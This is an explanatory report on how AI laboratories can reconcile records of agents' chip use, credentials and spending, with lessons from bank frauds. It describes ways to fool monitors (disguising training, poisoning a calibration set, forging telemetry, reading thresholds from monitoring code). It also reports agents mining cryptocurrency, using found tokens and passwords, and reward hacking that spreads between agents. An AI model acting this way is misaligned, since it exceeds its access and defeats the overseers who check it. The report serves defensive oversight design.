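Different kinds of computing also leave different physical traces, and in 2026 several groups tested whether an observer can use those traces to identify the kind of computing. Most of the groups were thinking of governments, which might one day need to verify that a company is not secretly training a model. A laboratory watching its own agents has an easier task in one respect, because it owns the building and can install its own meters.

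Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a current sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The detector caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, without having been trained on the one being tested. The fourth disguise spreads small training updates among a lot of inference. Kimpson reports that the detector caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent of the time after Gargiulo and Kulp added a second test.

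Fitting a sensor to every chip would be expensive. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work. If a laboratory had 5,000 chips running inference, that error rate would wrongly flag about 153 at each check.

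The classifier was weakest against new disguises designed by an evader who had studied how it worked, catching between 43 and 87 percent. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a company stealing the regulator's classifier. Such access may be ordinary inside a laboratory, where an agent that works on the company's code might also be able to read the monitoring code. The results also depend on the readings being genuine. Anyone with enough control over the software could forge them, including an agent with administrator access.

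Both classifiers are designed to detect training, but a laboratory wants to know whether a chip is doing its assigned job. Rahman and Tajdari's non-training data included 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining. Correctly labelling ROME's mining as "not training" would have helped only if someone had then compared the label with the job's description.

Kimpson tested a method that builds in this comparison. He recorded the current of one H200 chip while it did only declared work: reading prompts, generating text or standing idle. An algorithm learned the patterns in these recordings and flagged anything different, without seeing any examples of hidden training. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes in which training briefly replaced inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, although the chip was idle for all but half an hour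 of that time. When the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI, the alarm was on 99.8 percent of the time, while a classifier built to recognize training raised no alarm. Kimpson's method would therefore suit a case like ROME's better than the classifier would.

The monitor's weak point is the reference recording. The algorithm scores each five-second window for strangeness, and Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5 percent of a calibration set scored above it. He then added 18 windows of training to the 340 in that set. Training windows now made up just over 5 percent of the set (18 of 358), so the threshold rose to the level of their scores. The monitor no longer detected any of the best-hidden training run, in which training and inference shared the chip. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so an inspector would have noticed nothing.

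Macquarie's daily check also failed without any visible sign, because Klein's future-dated trades caused no breaks, just as if there had been no fraud. Kimpson recommends testing a monitor with work that should set it off, but the test has to resemble what someone might hide. His blinded monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary, undisguised training. Similarly, a test trade with an ordinary clearing date would have caused a break at Macquarie, and the bank would have concluded that its check worked.

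A research laboratory would struggle to use this method widely, because the reference has to include every kind of declared work and researchers constantly start new kinds of experiment. Kimpson's chip ran three kinds of work, all from one small model. When he left prompt reading out of the reference, the monitor flagged all prompt reading. In a rougher test, with a reference from a single day, the monitor flagged 29 percent of normal text generation on other days. Machines that serve one model to customers all day might be predictable enough for the method to work.

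A meter on the whole building is cheaper but much less sensitive. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging data about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a program that looked for this rhythm detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the program caught at least 87 percent of disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also raised the computing needed to nearly double or more.

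These figures apply to a run that uses most of the building's computing power. In the simulation, the main job took 90 percent of the AI equipment's peak power, and eight smaller training runs shared the rest whether or not there was anything to detect. The program had to ignore those smaller runs, and an agent using a few dozen chips would look like one of them.

All four studies also try to detect training among other kinds of work. If an agent has permission to train one model and uses some of the chips to train another, a classifier that correctly labels both jobs as training raises no alarm. Counting output and rerunning parts of the job are better suited to that case, but a small diversion could still be indistinguishable from normal variation in speed.

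### Credentials: approvals, issuers' logs and use

To check credentials, the laboratory needs three lists. The first records which credentials each agent or program is approved to hold, for what task and until when. The second shows which credentials are active and comes from the issuers, meaning the systems and outside companies that create them. The third consists of sign-in logs from the systems that accept the credentials.

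Totals are particularly misleading here. Suppose the inventory lists 400 approved credentials and the issuers list 412 active ones, a difference of 12. If 18 of the approved credentials were never issued, only 382 of the active ones are approved, and the other 30 are not. Those 30 are the most important discrepancies, and the laboratory can find them only by matching the lists name by name.

The sign-in logs can expose other problems. If a credential appears there but on no issuer's list, the laboratory has overlooked an issuer, or someone has forged the credential. If an agent signs in after its approval expired, nobody withdrew its access on time.

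A copied credential is harder to find because the original is approved, issued and in normal use, so only the circumstances of its use differ. Suppose an agent receives a key for a job that runs on one machine from 9 to 11 a.m., and the log shows a sign-in with that key from another machine at 3 p.m. The sign-in is a break because it matches no approved task. This check works only if each agent has its own short-lived keys. If twenty programs share one key that never expires, almost any sign-in looks normal. The check also can't detect a copy that hasn't been used yet.

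The check also covers only the laboratory's own credentials. When Mythos 5 used access tokens it had found in a local government's property map, the issuer and the sign-in logs were outside Anthropic, so Anthropic's three lists could have matched perfectly without revealing the use. To detect it, the laboratory would have had to compare the agent's outgoing connections with the sites its task required.

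### Money: the ledger and outside statements

Finance departments already reconcile their ledgers with bank and card statements, so tracking money requires fewer new procedures than tracking other resources. The main change is to record which agent made each payment and for which task, so that reviewers can check the payment's purpose as well as its amount. A $900 charge for rented machines may match the card statement but be unrelated to the agent's work.

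The statements should come straight from the bank or card company. If an agent that handles the company's accounts also downloads the statements, it would be in the same position as Klein was with the brokers' quotes. Payments and refunds should also be listed separately, because if an agent spends $50,000 and an unrelated refund of $50,000 arrives in the same account, the balance doesn't change.

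Cryptocurrency has an unusually good outside record because a public blockchain is a shared list of every transfer, which anyone can read and no single user can rewrite. The laboratory can easily check its own ledger against the blockchain for any address it knows it owns. But addresses usually carry no names, and anyone can create one in moments without asking a bank. An address created by an agent for itself would be missing from the ledger and from the list of addresses to check, much as account 88888 was missing from London's reports. If the agent filled that address by mining, no money would leave the company's accounts, and the laboratory would have to find the missing computing power instead.

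An agent can spend a lot of money before the bill arrives. If it starts 200 rented machines at $3 an hour each on the first of the month, they cost $14,400 a day, and the organization would not see them on a monthly invoice until they had cost more than $430,000. Daily usage reports from the cloud company would shorten the delay if someone compared them with the approved tasks.

### The central records that laboratories have described

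Most of what laboratories have disclosed about their own records comes from the incident reports of 2026. Anthropic evidently keeps searchable transcripts of its agents' work, and the ROME team kept telemetry and training logs. In both cases, people used the records to investigate after something had gone wrong. None of these accounts describes a routine check of chips, credentials or spending against an outside record.

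A search of a large archive can miss records, as Anthropic's first review missed the transcripts of the January 2026 break-in. Reconciling the transcripts with a list of test runs could have exposed the gap earlier. Every test run uses chips, so the scheduler or the cloud bill should list it, and each listed run should have a transcript in the review. If a transcript is missing, someone can look for it without knowing what the agent did.

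## Separating who acts, who approves and who records

Reconciliation fails if the person under scrutiny can write both records. Organizations guard against this by having different people act, approve and record, which is called segregation of duties. In a bank, a trader makes the deal, a supervisor or risk team decides whether to allow it, and the back office confirms and records it. A trader who wants to hide a position must then deceive the others or get their help.

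An employee who can order computers, approve the order and enter it in the accounts could send £50,000 of computers to a friend and record the cost as repairs. If a manager has to approve the order, the employee needs a reason that the manager will believe. If an accountant then enters the cost from the supplier's invoice, the employee can no longer record it as repairs. An accountant who only copied the employee's description into the books would add a second signature without checking what was bought.

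The division also depends on the separated parties not acting together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a rule on separation of duties in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), its catalogue of safeguards for computer systems. The rule requires an organization to identify the duties that need separating and set people's access permissions to match. NIST acknowledges the problem of collusion when it describes the rule's aim as reducing the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". If the employee, the manager and the accountant all agree to steal the computers, the rule will not stop them.

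### Three failures of separation in banks

Leeson ran both the trading and the back office at Barings in Singapore, so he could tell the settlements staff to change the prices of his own trades. A separate head of settlements would have had good reason to refuse such a request from a trader.

Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office in August 1994 and recommended that Leeson give up the back office, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia, but the bank did not act on this. According to the statement in Hansard, nobody at the bank accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities at any time in 1994, so it was unclear who should have made the change. The office's outside auditors nevertheless described its controls that year as satisfactory. Around the turn of 1995, Barings asked an executive, Gerald Ashley, to go to Singapore and supervise the back office, but he declined,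 The Independent reported.

Société Générale separated the duties, but its software did not enforce the separation. Only trading assistants were supposed to enter the provisions that Kerviel used to hide his earnings, but the system let traders enter them too.

The traders' assistants belonged to the operations division, did not report to the traders, and were supposed to provide a first check on their results and positions. Yet Kerviel's assistant entered almost 15 percent of the fictitious trades. He also entered seven provisions of more than EUR 50 million each without obtaining a valid explanation for them. In July 2007, when the middle office asked him about a discrepancy in the accounts, he asked Kerviel and passed on the answer unchanged. Kerviel's story seemed more credible to the middle office because it came from an independent department.

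Société Générale's inspectors reported signs of collusion between Kerviel and the assistant. On December 31, 2007, the assistant sent Kerviel an e-mail whose subject line gave a valuation of EUR 1,464,129,513, close to the EUR 1,487 million of earnings that the inspectors later reconstructed. The inspectors could not question the assistant during the criminal investigation and left the matter to the courts. He was cleared of charges on August 31, 2009, according to a lawyer quoted in Transparency International BiH's *Trader faces trial over alleged 7b fraud* (2009). The control would have failed even without collusion, because an assistant who enters whatever a trader asks for does not check the trader.

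A vacancy also weakened the separation. Kerviel's desk manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank did not replace him until April. In the meantime, the desk's most senior trader formally approved most of the monthly earnings without effectively checking them. In March, Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main operating centre. He built up his first very large index positions during the same months.

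Macquarie had a separate valuation team, but some of the team's evidence came from the trader. The FCA found that Klein had falsified at least 46 of the 73 broker quotes he sent the team between June 2020 and January 2022. In December 2020, for example, a broker e-mailed him a set of freight prices, and he sent the team an altered version the next day. When Macquarie closed his positions, the wrong valuations added $1.3 million to its loss.

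Klein also used private one-on-one chats with junior members of the team that checked his profits to agree how to treat discrepancies. Sometimes he then arranged for a tidy e-mail to go to the whole team, so the others would have seen the agreed answer but not the discussion behind it. On September 1, 2021, while discussing a difference of $700,000, he asked for an e-mail that he could approve with nobody else copied in.

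### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only with the mistakes that the first one makes and the second does not. Suppose that each reviewer misses a bad action with probability p. If their errors were independent, both would miss it with probability p². Their errors may instead have a correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same things. For two events with the same probability, the correlation is defined as:

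r = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives the chance that a bad action gets past both:

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

Dividing by p gives the chance that the second reviewer misses something the first has already missed, which is p + r(1 − p). With p = 0.1, the results are:

| Correlation r | Both miss | Second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
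| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate. The proportional increase is larger for better reviewers. If each misses only 1 percent of bad actions, two independent reviewers would both miss 1 in 10,000, but two with a correlation of 0.5 would both miss about 1 in 200.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent whose work is reviewed by a copy of the same model. The agent is the first reviewer, because it should recognize that its task does not permit it to rent more machines. If it fails to, a copy with the same training has to catch the mistake. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about code, adding that a reviewer without an outside specification has only the code to check against. Two models from the same family are then "two samples from the same prior", and the chance that both miss an error approaches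 the chance that one does.

Even for a copy, r can be less than 1, because models choose their words partly at random and a reviewer has different instructions and often different information. How far below 1 it falls has to be measured. The formula describes honest errors. If an agent hid something deliberately, a copy might share its aim and let it pass, and measuring ordinary mistakes would not show how likely that was.

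### How often models make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the kind of correlation the formula requires. Nine models from seven model families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. If two reviewers of agents had the same correlation and each missed 10 percent of bad actions, 4.5 percent would get past both, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent.

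Kohli also calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth. For k judges with an average correlation r, the number is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure for this set of sentences, so their errors were also correlated, but much less.

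These models were wrong on about a third of the pairs, many of which people found ambiguous. Their correlation on clear but rare violations could be higher or lower. Other studies suggest that shared mistakes are at least common:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random choices.
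- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people.

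None of these three figures belongs in the formula. The first two measure which wrong answer the models chose when they failed, and the third measures the size and direction of forecasting errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A laboratory that buys its reviewer from a competitor may therefore gain less independence as both companies' models improve.

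Studies of actual reviewing have more mixed results. *Broken by Default* (2026) showed models 89 pieces of their own code that a formal method had proved insecure, and the models recognized 70 of them as vulnerable. Review by the same model can therefore be useful, at least when the reviewer knows what kind of flaw to look for. But every piece of code in the test had a flaw, so a model that called everything insecure would have scored 100 percent.

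Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge an action more leniently when it appears in the conversation as their own earlier work than when someone presents the same action in a new conversation. An agent should therefore not review its own work at the end of the session that produced it.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared pairs of reviewers. One model had written 30 programs, tutorials and scripts, each with five planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's leading model found 56.7 percent. The improvement may not have come from independence, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, which may have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from a different company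 offered no advantage over the model that wrote the material.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports a much larger gap in reviews of scientific code, but the same difficulty affects it. A small Claude model wrote the code, and that model and one from OpenAI each reviewed it eight times. In one version of the test, the OpenAI model objected to 72.8 percent of the faulty code and 36 percent of the correct code. The Claude model barely told them apart, objecting to about 26 percent of the faulty code and 18 percent of the correct code. The two reviewers also differed in ability and settings, so the gap does not measure the effect of self-review alone.

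In Dong's tests on general code, the reviewer's threshold for blocking a program mattered as much as its ability to spot faults. A stronger Claude model blocked only 3.6 percent of the faulty programs, but it raised some objection, however minor, to 59.1 percent of them and to 34 percent of the correct ones. An approval system that used only the final verdict would therefore miss most of those warnings, but stopping work at every objection would also block about a third of the correct programs.

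Adding a reviewer that works differently may help more than adding a second model. Dong tested a simple program that checked whether the numbers in a report matched the results file and the log they came from. It caught all 49 reports with a mismatch, but none of the 25 in which someone had put the same false result in all three places. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25. Similarly, when an agent requests chips, a program could check the amount against the task's allowance, and a model could judge whether the task needs chips at all.

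### Cheating that spreads between agents

The correlation between agents also depends on what they see of one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The paper counts each session in which a model submitted work as a separate agent.

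Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed. The instructions prohibited changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that produced the expected wrong answer.

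Agents in teams could also open a file with the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, code was automatically labeled as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it didn't, so cheats were labeled as accepted and honest work as rejected. Vaid usually planted the first cheat and then changed one feature of this record at a time. The figures below come from several experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna.

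| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Agents also cheated without a cheating teammate. When Vaid told 68 agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents that had an empty team record and were not told this, 4 cheated.

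Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

The experiment with an AI reviewer is the most direct evidence on agents that check other agents. The reviewer was the same model as the workers, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. That is a better result for same-model review than the correlation studies would suggest, although the reviewer was comparing a flagrant violation with an explicit rule. Yet the record still showed other agents how to cheat, and 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat there also cheated.

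Vaid considers two explanations for the spread. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, and they may learn a working method from the cheat itself. The labels' large effect supports the first explanation, and agents' copying of rejected cheats supports the second. In an approval system, if a reviewer wrongly approves one agent's request for a second cloud account, other agents that can read the decision may take it as permission. If the reviewer rejects a request to get around a quota but leaves it visible, other agents may learn the method. A laboratory could limit both effects by showing decisions only to the agents concerned. Vaid has not tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

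Warnings worked better before a cheat was accepted. After an honest agent warned the team in its chat, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied one already marked as accepted in the record. An agent that reports a colleague after approval may therefore have little influence on the others.

Vaid's experiments tested whether workers copy cheats, not whether reviewers become more lenient after seeing bad decisions, so the second possibility remains an inference. Every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass, and no agent took chips, credentials or money. Models also differed greatly. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17 to 58 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model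 copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on how the models are tested.

Cheating also carried over less when a new agent took over. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent had only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. This is a reason to use a fresh reviewer for each decision, as well as to keep reviewers from seeing other agents' conversations.

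### Dividing the powers of an agent

An agent can act only through the access it has, so a laboratory can use software to enforce a division of duties more strictly than a bank can with written procedures. The table shows one way to divide the powers over chips, credentials and money.

| Action | What the agent can do | Who decides | Who keeps the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a job within the task's allowance | Start it | Nobody needs to, each time | The scheduler |
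| Use many more chips | Ask | A person responsible for the chips | The scheduler |
| Open an account or get a new credential | Ask | A person on the security team | The service that issues it |
| Pay someone | Prepare the payment | A person in finance | The bank or card company |
| Start another agent | Pass on part of its own access | A person, if the new agent needs more | The identity service |

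Each AI agent first needs its own identity. If it works under an engineer's account, it may inherit the engineer's authority to approve requests. It could request 512 chips and then approve the request through the engineer's open session, and the log would record the approval as the engineer's. If the agent has a separate identity, the approval system can reject any decision that does not come from an authorized person.

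The agent's credentials should cover one task and expire when that task ends. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a training run between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. Its credential might let it read one code repository and use up to 64 chips until 7 a.m. Any copy the agent saved would stop working at the same time. If the work took longer, the agent would have to request a new credential from a service it could not control. This also makes the inventory of active credentials easier to check, because old ones expire automatically.

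An agent must not be able to extend its own access or start another agent with wider permissions than its own, since it could then give that agent the work. An agent and those it starts should also share a single allowance of any limited resource, such as chips. Even if no new agent could have more than its parent, an agent with 64 chips could start ten others with 64 each, and the group could use 704. The new agents' credentials should expire no later than their parent's. The record also has to show the whole chain of delegation, from the engineer who assigned the task to the agent that acted.

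An agent should not choose its own reviewer, write the reviewer's instructions or start it as a subordinate. Each approval should also apply to one exact request. In CrossAudit, the reviewing system that Dong tested, each approval is tied to the version of the files that the reviewer read, so an agent cannot get approval for one version and then submit another. The system also refuses to run if the author and the reviewer come from the same company. A failed automatic check blocks the work whatever the AI reviewer concludes.

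The agent should be able to add entries to the logs but not change or delete old ones. NIST's catalogue recommends that the staff who administer access to a system not also administer its audit records. For an agent that maintains the laboratory's infrastructure, this may mean excluding the logging system from its work, even when the agent could repair a fault there fastest.

This separation depends on keeping the approvers' credentials away from agents. An agent that finds an approver's password in a file can approve its own requests, much as Kerviel could enter provisions that were meant for his assistant. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found a password this way, and it led to administrator access. Requiring approvers to use a physical security key would make it much harder for an agent to approve its own requests.

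Standards for agents are still at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and asked for comments on how organizations should identify agents, limit their access and log their actions. One question was how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. Somebody would still have to estimate that access under the shared allowance described above, but the allowance would limit the damage from a wrong estimate.

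AI laboratories have published some of their access rules, which mainly cover employees and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). OpenAI wrote in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that access to storage containing weights required approval from more than one person and expired after a set time. A model helped staff find the right role to request, but authorized people made the decision. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorize access to its weights. These rules already include most of the separation described here. Extending them to agents would mean also covering chips, accounts and payments, and never counting an agent as one of the required approvers.

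### Delay and automatic approval

Human approval would slow down the agent that is repairing the training run. If it made forty attempts overnight and each needed a ten-minute approval, it would spend 6 hours and 40 minutes waiting. If nobody was on duty, it would be stuck at the first attempt until morning.

Having people approve every request also takes many staff. If a laboratory had 1,000 agents, each making forty requests a day, reviewing all 40,000 requests at five minutes each would occupy about 417 people for eight hours. If only two requests per agent needed a decision, 21 people could handle them. This is the main argument for letting agents act freely within a small allowance and asking people only about the exceptions. However, nobody approves what an agent does within its allowance, so the laboratory must rely on its records to find misuse there.

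A more serious objection is that people stop reading what they approve. A person who spends five minutes on each request can decide 96 in an eight-hour day. If one request in a thousand is bad, that person will see a bad one about every two weeks, and could approve everything without looking and still be right 99.9 percent of the time. Engineers complain about delays, while careless approvals rarely have consequences. At Société Générale, a senior trader formally approved the desk's earnings in early 2007, which met the requirement for a signature but provided no actual control.

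The objection is a good reason to keep approvals rare and to choose carefully what an approver sees. An agent's written explanation of why it needs 512 chips resembles the broker quotes that passed through Klein. The approver should instead see the assigned task, the chips already in use, the amount requested and the cost, all taken from systems the agent cannot edit. The laboratory can test its approvers, as it would test a monitor, by adding a few plausible false requests that they should refuse.

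Even an inattentive person can be a useful second reviewer if their mistakes are unrelated to the AI reviewer's. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10 percent of bad requests. Adding a copy with the same miss rate, whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, reduces this to 5.5 percent. Adding a person who misses half of all bad requests, but independently, reduces it to 5 percent. But the person has to decide before seeing the AI reviewer's recommendation. If they follow the recommendation, or see only the requests the AI reviewer flagged, the miss rate returns to at least 10 percent.

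## Limits, alerts and the monitoring of unusual activity

An agent that stays within its allowance needs no approval, so if it diverts part of that allowance, only monitoring can reveal it. One kind of monitoring compares amounts with limits fixed in advance. A hard limit blocks anything above it, while a soft limit lets it through and alerts a reviewer. The other kind looks for unusual patterns by comparing activity with what is normal for the same agent, similar agents or the task.

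Suppose a hard limit prevents an agent from using more than 1,000 GPU-hours a day. If the agent uses 990 every day on a task for which similar agents need 300, the limit has no effect, and only a comparison with those agents would reveal the extra 690. The comparison is harder to set up than the limit, because someone has to decide which agents are similar and how large a difference deserves attention.

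Traders at Macquarie and Société Générale got around the banks' limits, but a fairly simple search for patterns in each bank's data would have identified them.

### Macquarie: a known threshold and an unread spreadsheet

The team that checked profits at Macquarie had to investigate backdated trades only if their net effect on the result was more than $50,000. If some trades added $400,000 and others subtracted $380,000, the net effect would be $20,000, and nobody would have to look at any of them. According to the FCA, the team told Klein about the threshold, and he learned that it might not challenge him much over smaller amounts. He entered offsetting fictitious trades to keep his desk's figure under $50,000, and sometimes asked the team for an adjustment that would do the same.

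A bank can hardly keep such a threshold secret from people who work under it, since they notice which trades prompt questions. An AI agent could learn it the same way or by reading the monitoring code. Random checks below the threshold are harder to avoid. If the team had examined a random 5 percent of the smaller backdated trades, someone who entered 100 of them would have had a 0.6 percent chance of escaping every check (0.95¹⁰⁰).

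Klein had to keep postponing his fictitious trades, which inevitably left a pattern. He cancelled, amended or backdated 9,269 trades over 19 months, an average of about 490 a month, compared with about 210 for everyone else on the desk combined. But until May 2021, supervisors' weekly report on such changes left out futures cleared on an exchange, the type of trade Klein was faking. From then on, the report's spreadsheet listed them among thousands of lines. The FCA accepted that supervisors could not practically read the spreadsheet, so they relied on a summary table in the e-mail.

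The table sorted the changes into those explained by an automatic rule, those explained by the operational risk team, and those a senior member of staff still had to explain. Trades like Klein's fell into the first group, so the table never highlighted them. It also had no breakdown by trader. If the report had covered every trade, one extra column would have shown that a junior trader made 70 percent of his desk's changes. Macquarie's internal auditors had pointed out in February 2020, four months before the first fictitious trade, that supervisors received no analysis of trends. The committee in charge of the report was supposed to meet every quarter but did not do so regularly, and it never discussed the report's content or format.

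### Société Générale: a limit on the net position

On October 24, 2007, the market-risk department at Société Générale reported by e-mail that Kerviel's desk had exceeded its EUR 125 million limit by EUR 10 million. He had kept shares in three companies overnight, including EUR 16 million of Deutsche Bank. Kerviel replied and confirmed the breach, and his manager did not investigate the cause. A week later, his concealed position in index futures reached EUR 30 billion. The limit had worked for the shares, which he had not disguised. It missed the futures because it applied to the net position, where fictitious trades cancelled them out.

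A limit on the gross position would have applied to the sum of the real and fictitious trades, roughly EUR 60 billion. The Société Générale inspectors found that the bank had no control on positions with a high nominal value, meaning the full value of the contracts before opposite trades are offset. They thought this control would probably have exposed the trader, as would a review of cancelled trades. In January 2008 the bank updated its trading handbook to make desk managers responsible for checking both net and gross positions daily, but it had not yet circulated the new version when it discovered the fraud.

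Accounting staff noticed the gross amounts and raised seven alerts during 2007 about large movements in the accounts of Kerviel's main operating centre. In April, two off-balance-sheet accounts moved by EUR 52 billion and EUR 54 billion. But the staff only had to check that the bank's management data explained the balances, so a movement of any size could pass if the two sets of figures agreed.

A single gross limit for the whole division would have worked poorly in a business like Kerviel's, where honest arbitrage also needs enormous gross positions. It would have been either too high to catch him early or low enough to flag many of his colleagues every day. The limit has to depend on the trader's assignment. The choice of comparison matters for earnings too. Kerviel did not stand out in the arbitrage division, where the EUR 25 million he declared from trading on the bank's own account in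 2007 placed him 15th among 143 traders. But the inspectors calculated that his assigned activity could have earned him only about EUR 3 million.

### Seventy-four alerts

Accounts of the fraud disagree about how many warnings the bank received. The news article *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* gives 93, a figure that probably comes from the inspectors' interim report of February 2008. Their final report, from May, lists 74 alerts, counting any e-mail exchange in which a control team raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. Of these, 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked and 10 had no established link.

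Sorting the 74 by the check that produced them gives this picture:

| Check | Alerts | Directly linked to the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Market-risk limits and stress tests | 25 | 2 |
| Monthly comparison of front-office and accounting figures | 13 | 12 |
| Trades rejected or missing a proper counterparty | 10 | 9 |
| Review of accounting balances | 7 | 0 |
| Checks on how staff had entered trades | 6 | 3 |
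| Comparison with other companies in the group | 5 | 5 |
| Other checks | 8 | 8 |

The market-risk department raised a third of the alerts, but only two of its alerts were directly linked to the fraud. Its analysts blamed the excesses on recurring problems with recording trades in the computer systems. They told Kerviel and his managers about each excess and made sure the figure returned to normal. Ten of their alerts came in August 2007, when he closed his first very large position in index futures.

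Checks for badly formed or unmatched trades were much more closely tied to the fraud, but staff generally accepted an explanation or a correction from Kerviel's side. In June 2007, for example, a comparison with the subsidiary ClickOptions showed differences of EUR 1.1 billion and EUR 0.5 billion. The team that found them asked the operations division, which blamed a wrongly entered counterparty. The team did not tell its superiors, because the procedure did not require it, even for amounts this large.

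About a dozen teams handled these alerts, and each knew mainly about its own. By the end of June 2007, the teams had raised more than 20 alerts that the inspectors later linked directly to the fraud. A list of open and closed alerts for each trader would have shown them all together, seven months before the bank discovered the position. One of the last alerts eventually led to the discovery.

A laboratory can build these lessons into its rules for closing an alert about an agent. Reviewers already need evidence that the agent did not supply. Some further rules follow from the way Kerviel's alerts ended:

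- Above a set amount, the reviewer has to tell a superior, even if the explanation seems good.
- A third alert about the same agent or task within a month goes to someone who can see the earlier ones.
- A different reviewer reopens a random sample of closed alerts and repeats the work.

Only the last rule measures whether the others work. It takes staff time, and the middle office at Société Générale was already short-staffed throughout 2007.

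### Merrill Lynch: activity that scored below 20

Alerts can also fail before anyone reads them. On June 29, 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the broker Merrill Lynch $7.5 million for not reporting suspicious transactions. The case concerns customers' accounts, not employees, but the monitoring system resembles those now used to monitor AI agents.

Merrill relied on software run by its parent, Bank of America. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), the software combined related alerts into groups and gave each group a risk score. Investigators examined only the groups that scored 20 or more.

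The bank regularly sampled groups that scored below the threshold to estimate how many would have required a report to the government. From at least April 2020, the samples showed that some kinds of low-scoring group required reports at a high rate, in some instances higher than the rate for groups that investigators did examine. Bank of America and Merrill nevertheless left the threshold unchanged until December 2023. The unreported activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars, including large transfers in round amounts and cash transactions that customers seemed to have split up to avoid notice. When Merrill reviewed old groups using a lower threshold, it filed numerous reports. It settled without admitting the findings.

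The software could also miss slow activity. If a group of events had not reached 20 points after 13 months, events that were 13 months old dropped out without investigation, and the newer ones formed a new group. Suppose the score were a simple sum, and a customer did something worth 1.5 points every month. The total would reach 19.5 after 13 months and stay there, because each new event would replace an old one, so the customer could continue for years without an investigation.

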